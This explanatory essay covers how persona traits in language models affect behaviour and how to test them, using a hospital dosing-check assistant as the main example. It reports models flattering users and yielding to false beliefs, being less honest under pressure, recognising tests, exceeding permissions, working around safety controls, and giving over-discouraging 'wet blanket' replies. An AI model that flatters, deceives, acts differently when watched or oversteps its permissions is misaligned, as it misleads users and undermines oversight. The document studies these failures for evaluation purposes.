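Shi and colleagues also compared prompts, and the results depended heavily on the model. The earlier study's warm prompt lowered Llama 8B's score on medical reasoning to 0.22, from 0.43 with a plain prompt asking for direct, accurate answers. GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher on the same test with the warm prompt, at 0.63 compared with 0.61.

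Another prompt asked for warmth where appropriate but told the model never to let it compromise accuracy. With this prompt, Llama 8B scored 0.47 on medical reasoning, and its honesty rose from 0.50 to 0.85. GPT-4o mini's honesty rose from 0.12 to 0.66. Sycophancy barely improved in GPT-4o mini, which still chose the user's opinion 89% of the time. Llama 8B still did so 77% of the time. A sentence about accuracy is easy to add and probably worth including in a warm persona prompt, but it does not stop the model from deferring to the user.

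### Agreeable characters

Agreeableness is the Big Five trait closest to warmth, and a developer might expect an agreeable character to agree with users too readily. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested this in 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. They wrote 275 characters, including a monk who prays for the suffering and an investor who strips struggling firms of their assets. Each model used a 40-item questionnaire to rate how agreeable every character was, then played the character while responding to 4,950 opinions, many ending with a question such as "Don't you agree?"

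Agreeing scored 1, partly agreeing or partly disagreeing 0.5, and disagreeing 0. In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users significantly more often. The table shows four of those nine models and the four in which the link was absent or reversed. Agreement is the average score, as a percentage, for the less agreeable and more agreeable halves of the characters.

| Model | Correlation of agreeableness and agreement | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half | No character |
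|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 1% | 9% | 36% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 3% | 9% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 25% | 33% | 46% |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 39% | 42% | 48% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 62% | 57% | 37% |
| Yi 6B Chat | −0.29 | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 41% | 40% | 39% |

Despite the high correlations, the two halves differed slightly, by at most about 8 percentage points in any model. The abstract reports an effect size of 2.33 for SmolLM3 3B, but the paper's tables list 0.46 for that model and at most 1.28 for any other.

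Most of the models also agreed with users less when playing a character than when playing none. The line that Shah and colleagues fitted for Llama 3.1 8B predicts 24% agreement from the most agreeable character possible, compared with 36% with no character. So a developer who replaces a plain assistant with an agreeable character may end up with one that agrees with users less. In Gemma 3 1B, however, playing a character raised agreement from 37% to about 59%.

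Not all of this agreement should be called sycophancy. The opinions were debatable, for instance that schools should abolish grades, so a character could agree because the view suits it. The investor and the monk also differ in much more than agreeableness. The study is better evidence that a character's disposition affects how often it agrees than that this disposition makes a model abandon the truth. Han and colleagues found that adjectives such as "supportive" and "compassionate" hardly changed how often models gave in on moral dilemmas, which is consistent with the small gaps here.

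### How a change of tone becomes a change of substance

Ibrahim and colleagues had predicted that warmer models would make more errors. People often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship, so in the human text that models learn from, warm language tends to appear alongside agreement with what someone believes. Training a model to use warmer language could therefore also make it more likely to agree with users, even if every fact in the training examples is correct.

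The larger losses with sad and mistaken users fit this account, since people soften the truth in those situations. Closeness had no clear effect, which fits it less well. Another possibility is that human raters rewarded warm replies over correct ones during the models' original training, and that the new training strengthened the habit. Neither study tested these explanations against each other.

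Setting any trait could change other behaviour too, because a trait word stands for a whole cluster of human behaviour. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that models trained to avoid risk also came to prefer immediate rewards, though most other side effects were small. It draws on the persona selection model to explain this. A statement like "I am risk-averse" gives the model information about its whole character, while a rule such as "Whenever X, I do Y" applies only to one situation.

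This gives the hospital a reason to train on specific rules for checking orders where it can. But narrow training can also be unsafe. In earlier experiments, fine-tuning models on insecure code or bad advice led them to recommend illegal acts and express disturbing views on unrelated subjects.

Side effects can also improve safety. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model towards nervousness reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 25.3% to 21.1%, while steering it towards dependability changed the share by only 0.4 points. Some other traits made the model less safe. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) suggests that persona vectors may partly overlap with whatever makes a model refuse. In its tests, the overlap mostly improved safety, with an exception for sycophancy in Llama.

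Developers can't rely on ordinary benchmarks to reveal unwelcome changes. After Qwen 32B was trained to be warmer, its MMLU score rose slightly, from 81.7% to 82.9%, but its accuracy with sad users who stated a false belief fell from 76.8% to 49.3%. MMLU doesn't test whether a model gives wrong answers to please users, which can be a problem in real products. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after it made the model more sycophantic.

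The training data may give an earlier warning. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fed sets of false statements to Qwen2.5 7B before any fine-tuning and measured the model's activity along persona vectors. Within a subject such as sport, sets with more serious falsehoods generally scored higher for dishonesty and overconfidence. But the starting levels differed so much between subjects that no single cut-off separated good data from bad. A developer could use the method to compare two versions of the same training set, but not to certify one set as safe.

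If the hospital wants friendlier notes, it could separate the tone from the decision by having one model check the order and record its verdict, and another then reword the note. Ibrahim and colleagues used similar rewriting to make their training data, with instructions to preserve the facts. The hospital would still have to check that the rewording had not softened "hold this order" into a suggestion.

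The two are harder to separate in the novelists' assistant, because its opinion of a chapter is a large part of what it offers. A warm assistant might praise a weak ending to a discouraged writer, and there is no answer key to check that praise against. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. The developers could show their assistant the same weak chapter twice, once from a cheerful writer and once from a miserable one, and see whether its criticism changes.

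## Testing a trait before deployment

Before the hospital's assistant checks real orders, its developers need evidence of how it will behave. Psychologists face a similar problem when they use a test to make a decision about someone, and their method also works for models.

### Validation as an argument

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional bodies, calls for validity to be judged separately for each use of a score. Michael Kane, a testing specialist, turned this idea into a procedure. You state the claim, list the assumptions it depends on, and look for evidence on each, starting with those you trust least.

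The hospital might claim that on a night shift, with pharmacists still reviewing every order, the assistant will hold at least 95% of orders with a serious dosing error and no more than 4% of good orders. The claim might also include that the assistant will ask for information it needs when the record lacks it, and will check the four-hundredth order as fully as the first. The table lists what the claim depends on.

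| What must be true | Evidence for it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key is right | two pharmacists check each test order separately | a dose that looks too high is normal for that patient |
| Other orders would give the same result | many different orders, worded in different ways | the test orders all follow one template |
| The test resembles the night shift | incomplete records, long sessions, insistent doctors | the developers used tidy records |
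| The assistant behaves the same when nobody is testing it | a silent trial on real orders | it recognises test orders |
| Holding an order prevents harm | records of what pharmacists do next | they override most holds without reading them |

Conscientiousness does not appear in any of these rows. To attribute the result to the trait, the developers would also need to compare the model with versions that lack it.

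Lin recommends manipulation checks, which confirm that an intervention changed what the researcher intended to change. A questionnaire score can serve as one, but it is only a small part of the evidence. If the assistant's conscientiousness score stays in the middle of the scale after the developers add a trait prompt, something may be wrong with the prompt. Even if the score rises, they still need evidence for every row of the table.

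### Turning the claim into measurements

The developers can start from real past orders with the patients' names removed.

- **Catching a wrong dose.** Pharmacists change the dose in some of the orders. The assistant must hold the order and name the right problem. A hold for the wrong reason counts as a miss, because a pharmacist may dismiss it.
- **Asking when data are missing.** The developers delete something the check requires, such as a child's weight. The assistant must ask for it, and fails if it guesses or approves the order. In other orders they delete something irrelevant, so that an assistant that queries everything doesn't get a high score.
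- **Checking fully late in a session.** The log shows which parts of the record the assistant opened. The developers compare the first 50 orders of a session with the last 50, and shuffle the orders between sessions so that the late ones aren't harder.

They also need plenty of good orders, or they won't notice an assistant that catches every error by holding everything.

### Four versions of the assistant

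To find out whether the trait helps, the developers give the same orders to four versions of the model. The default version has a system prompt that describes the job. The other three each add something to that prompt: a conscientious persona, a careless persona, or a plain instruction to check each dose against the patient's weight, allergies and kidney function and to ask if any of these is missing. The results below are invented.

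| Version | Dosing errors missed (of 500) | Failed to ask for missing data (of 200) | Full checks, first and last 50 orders | Good orders held (of 1,000) | Unlisted problems caught (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20 | 32 | 99%, 91% | 30 | 61 |
| Conscientious | 12 | 10 | 99%, 92% | 70 | 66 |
| Careless | 95 | 140 | 80%, 55% | 12 | 35 |
| Plain instruction | 11 | 8 | 99%, 97% | 35 | 62 |

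The careless version is included to check the test itself. If it had done as well as the default, that would have meant either that the orders were too easy to reveal carelessness or that the persona had no effect.

The relevant comparison is between the conscientious version's 12 missed errors and the default's 20. All the versions checked the same orders, so only the orders where these two disagree help show which is better. Suppose the default alone missed 14 errors and the conscientious version alone missed 6. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time, so the developers can't yet say that the persona reduces missed errors.

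The plain instruction did about as well on errors as the conscientious persona and caused half as many needless holds. On a night with 1,980 good orders, the persona would hold about 139 and the plain instruction about 69. The persona's rate, 7% of good orders, is also over the 4% limit in the claim.

The trait is most likely to help with the problems in the last column, because none of the prompts mentions them. A pharmacist who hasn't seen the prompts writes all 100, including an order meant for another patient with the same surname. The difference between 66 and 62 is too small to mean much. If a larger set of problems confirmed it, the developers could try a fifth version that combines the persona with the instruction.

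### Varying the conditions

Traits can fade over a conversation and change with language, so the developers should test at different points in a conversation and in different languages. Suppose each order can appear in neat or messy wording, early or late in the conversation, in English or Spanish, and with or without a doctor pressing for approval, which makes 16 combinations. The developers don't need to run every order in all 16. They can assign each order one combination at random and use the same assignment for all four versions. About 250 of the 500 wrong doses will then be in Spanish. If Spanish orders make up less than half of orders in real use, the developers have to give them less weight when they estimate the overall miss rate.

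The doctor should be right in half of the test cases where a doctor insists. If the doctors were always wrong, an assistant that never changed its mind would get a perfect score for resisting sycophancy. The developers should also ask ordinary questions about medicines and have the assistant answer in its own words, because training for warmth made some models less accurate on such answers without lowering their multiple-choice scores.

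Developers can do most of the scoring with an answer key, but people have to judge whether a note is clear and whether a question to the doctor makes sense. These raters shouldn't know which version they are reading. Removing the label may not be enough to hide it, since raters may recognize a conscientious persona by its phrasing. To check, the developers can ask raters to guess the version. If they guess right much more than a quarter of the time, their ratings may reflect what they expect from that version.

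Finally, the developers need to test their prompts on orders they never used while writing them. Lin advises researchers to refine a prompt on one set of examples and confirm it on another. Otherwise, the prompt can fit the quirks of the first set. Choosing the best of four versions has a similar effect, because the top score is probably partly due to luck.

Advanced models may also recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic looked at the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's scoring linked a choice the model made to signs that it was treating the situation as a test. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

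The hospital should therefore also run a silent trial, in which the assistant checks real orders but nobody acts on its verdicts. The hospital can compare those verdicts with pharmacists' decisions on the same orders, which are an imperfect standard.

### How many orders are enough

With 11 misses in 500, the developers can be 95% confident that the plain version's true miss rate is below about 3.6%, provided the orders are independent and resemble real ones. A similar result on fresh orders would support the hospital's claim that the assistant catches at least 95% of errors. But suppose the hospital later wants the assistant to approve orders without a pharmacist, and will accept only one missed error in 1,000.

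A simple rule gives the size of the test. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for a small p gives

p ≈ 3/n

If the assistant catches all the errors in a test of 300 wrong orders, the developers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, they need to test it on about 3,000 wrong orders without a miss. At 20 serious errors a night, the hospital would take 150 nights to collect that many.

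A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developers would then need about 4,700 orders. They should expect at least one miss, because even an assistant that misses only 1 error in 2,000, half the rate the hospital allows, has a 78% chance of missing at least one in 3,000.

The developers might try to save work by writing 300 wrong orders and running each of them ten times. But an assistant that catches an error once will probably catch the same error again, so the ten runs provide much less information than ten different orders would. A rough correction is

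effective number = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per order and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same order. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 545 independent ones and the bound is 0.55%. If ρ is 1, they are worth 300 and the bound is 1%. Nobody can estimate ρ from a test with no failures, so the safe course is to count orders and ignore repeats. Lin calls the mistake of treating dependent observations as independent "pseudoreplication".

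Different orders can also depend on each other. Three thousand orders made by changing the numbers in one template are closer to one independent test than to 3,000. Orders checked in the same conversation also share its history, including any early mistake.

### An assistant for novelists

For the novelists' assistant, average quality and variety matter more than the worst suggestion, so its developers need a different test.

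To compare quality, testers could show novelists pairs of suggestions for the same chapter, one from the default and one from the open persona, without saying which is which. With 300 pairs from different chapters, the share preferring the persona has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a 60% preference from an even split. The comparison should also include suggestions produced with a plain instruction such as "offer an unexpected idea".

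To test for variety, the developers should run the same prompt many times, although that was the wrong way to bound the hospital's failure rate. Suppose 50 writers ask for a plot twist. If the assistant gives 20 of them the same twist and each of the other 30 a different one, two writers picked at random have a 16% chance of having the same twist (190 of 1,225 pairs). If it instead gives each of 25 twists to two writers, the chance is 2%.

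### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the default personality of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days, although it had passed most of the company's tests. The update was meant to make the personality feel "more intuitive and effective", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

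OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a training reward for replies like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

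The new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, including the behaviour tests. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy either, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' doubts.

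The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, as well as flattering them. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems of personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (making things up) as reasons to block a launch, even when the other figures looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It planned to give users a choice of default personalities.

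More user trials of the same kind probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake. OpenAI was assuming that people prefer replies that are good for them. User trials depend on that assumption, and a sycophantic model is likely to do well in them. The hospital would be making the same assumption if it judged the assistant by how much the doctors like it. If OpenAI had written down its assumptions, someone could have questioned this one.

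### What suppliers test

AI companies now publish some tests of character in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an automated audit that covers character traits, misleading users and cooperation with misuse, alongside separate tests of honesty. Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did, which should concern a hospital with insistent doctors. It was less likely than earlier models to say falsely that it had finished a task. It was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions in system prompts to state falsehoods it judged fairly harmless.

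Other cards check for both too much and too little of a trait. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A company that measured only sycophancy would have missed the second change. The card for Claude Mythos Preview lists tests for destructive or reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goal, which come close to testing for carelessness.

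Anthropic also measures how well its models follow Claude's constitution. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, an outside summary of the method, one model invents situations in which the constitution calls for something different from what a generally well-behaved model would do. The replies are then scored from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. Developers could similarly test a trait in situations where it would lead the model to act differently than it would by default.

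OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑6 Astra* includes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The improvement is clearly large, but the number of trials determines how low we can conclude GPT-6 Astra's true rate is. No failures in 100 independent trials would be consistent with a rate of almost 3%, and no failures in 1,000 with a rate of 0.3%. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, noting that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

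These results can help the hospital choose a supplier, but they don't describe the hospital's assistant, which has a different system prompt and a different job. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat product improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. The hospital's prompt could just as easily change other behaviour, for better or worse.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets standards for the behaviour that a trait is supposed to produce, though it doesn't regulate personality itself. The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people. The system's instructions must state its level of accuracy and how the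 provider measured it. A provider might meet that last requirement by reporting a miss rate on a described set of orders, but not just by calling its assistant conscientious.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of such products, so the duties may not apply to the hospital's assistant until 2028. The novelists' assistant probably won't count as high-risk.

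The rules apply to a system already in use before its compliance date only if its design later changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model might well count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act gives no figure for acceptable accuracy, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions. A checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, *Article 15*, suggests that a provider could show documented error rates and limits, tests under difficult conditions, accuracy thresholds that suit the intended use, and a system that alerts people when performance drops.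 The hospital's test plan would produce nearly all of this evidence.

### After release

Some failures are too rare for a test of practical size to find reliably. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1's use inside the company, it found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, a test with 3,000 trials would have about a 26% chance of including even one such case.

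The hospital can keep testing while the assistant works. Each night it could insert 20 wrong orders for invented patients, set up so that none can reach the pharmacy, and raise an alarm if the assistant misses three or more. If the true miss rate is 2%, a false alarm will occur about once in 140 nights. If the rate jumps to 10%, the alarm will go off after about three nights on average. The hospital can also use the logs to track measures that need no planted orders, such as how often the assistant opens the patient's record and how often pharmacists override a hold.

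The hospital should repeat the full comparison after any change to the model, and retest after any change to the system prompt. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, and Lin warns that providers sometimes update a model without announcing it. The hospital should therefore ask its supplier for a fixed version, record which version and settings it tested, and keep the old version running until the new one has passed on the same orders and some new ones. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the European Commission still has to publish guidance on monitoring AI systems after release.

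### Does the testing cost more than the trait is worth?

Writing 3,000 wrong orders and having two pharmacists check them, at five minutes each, would take about 500 hours. A developer might reasonably object that a sentence in a system prompt doesn't justify three months of a pharmacist's time.

Most of that cost has nothing to do with the trait, though, because the hospital has to know how many errors its assistant misses whatever prompt it uses. Once the orders exist, testing the two personas means running the orders through the assistant twice more, once with each persona, which costs little beyond computing and some extra rating.

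The objection is stronger when the trait's likely benefit is small. Suppose a persona lowers the miss rate from 4% to 3%, which would spare the hospital one missed error every five nights. The developers would need about 5,300 wrong orders for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, or fewer if both versions check the same ones. Many developers can't run a test that large, and a shop's chatbot doesn't need one. A shop can try a friendly persona on a few dozen conversations and drop it if customers complain.

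A hospital that lacks the resources to test whether the persona helps should use the plain instruction instead. It still has to test the instruction, but developers can see which test cases to write from "ask if the weight is missing", which they can't do from "be conscientious".
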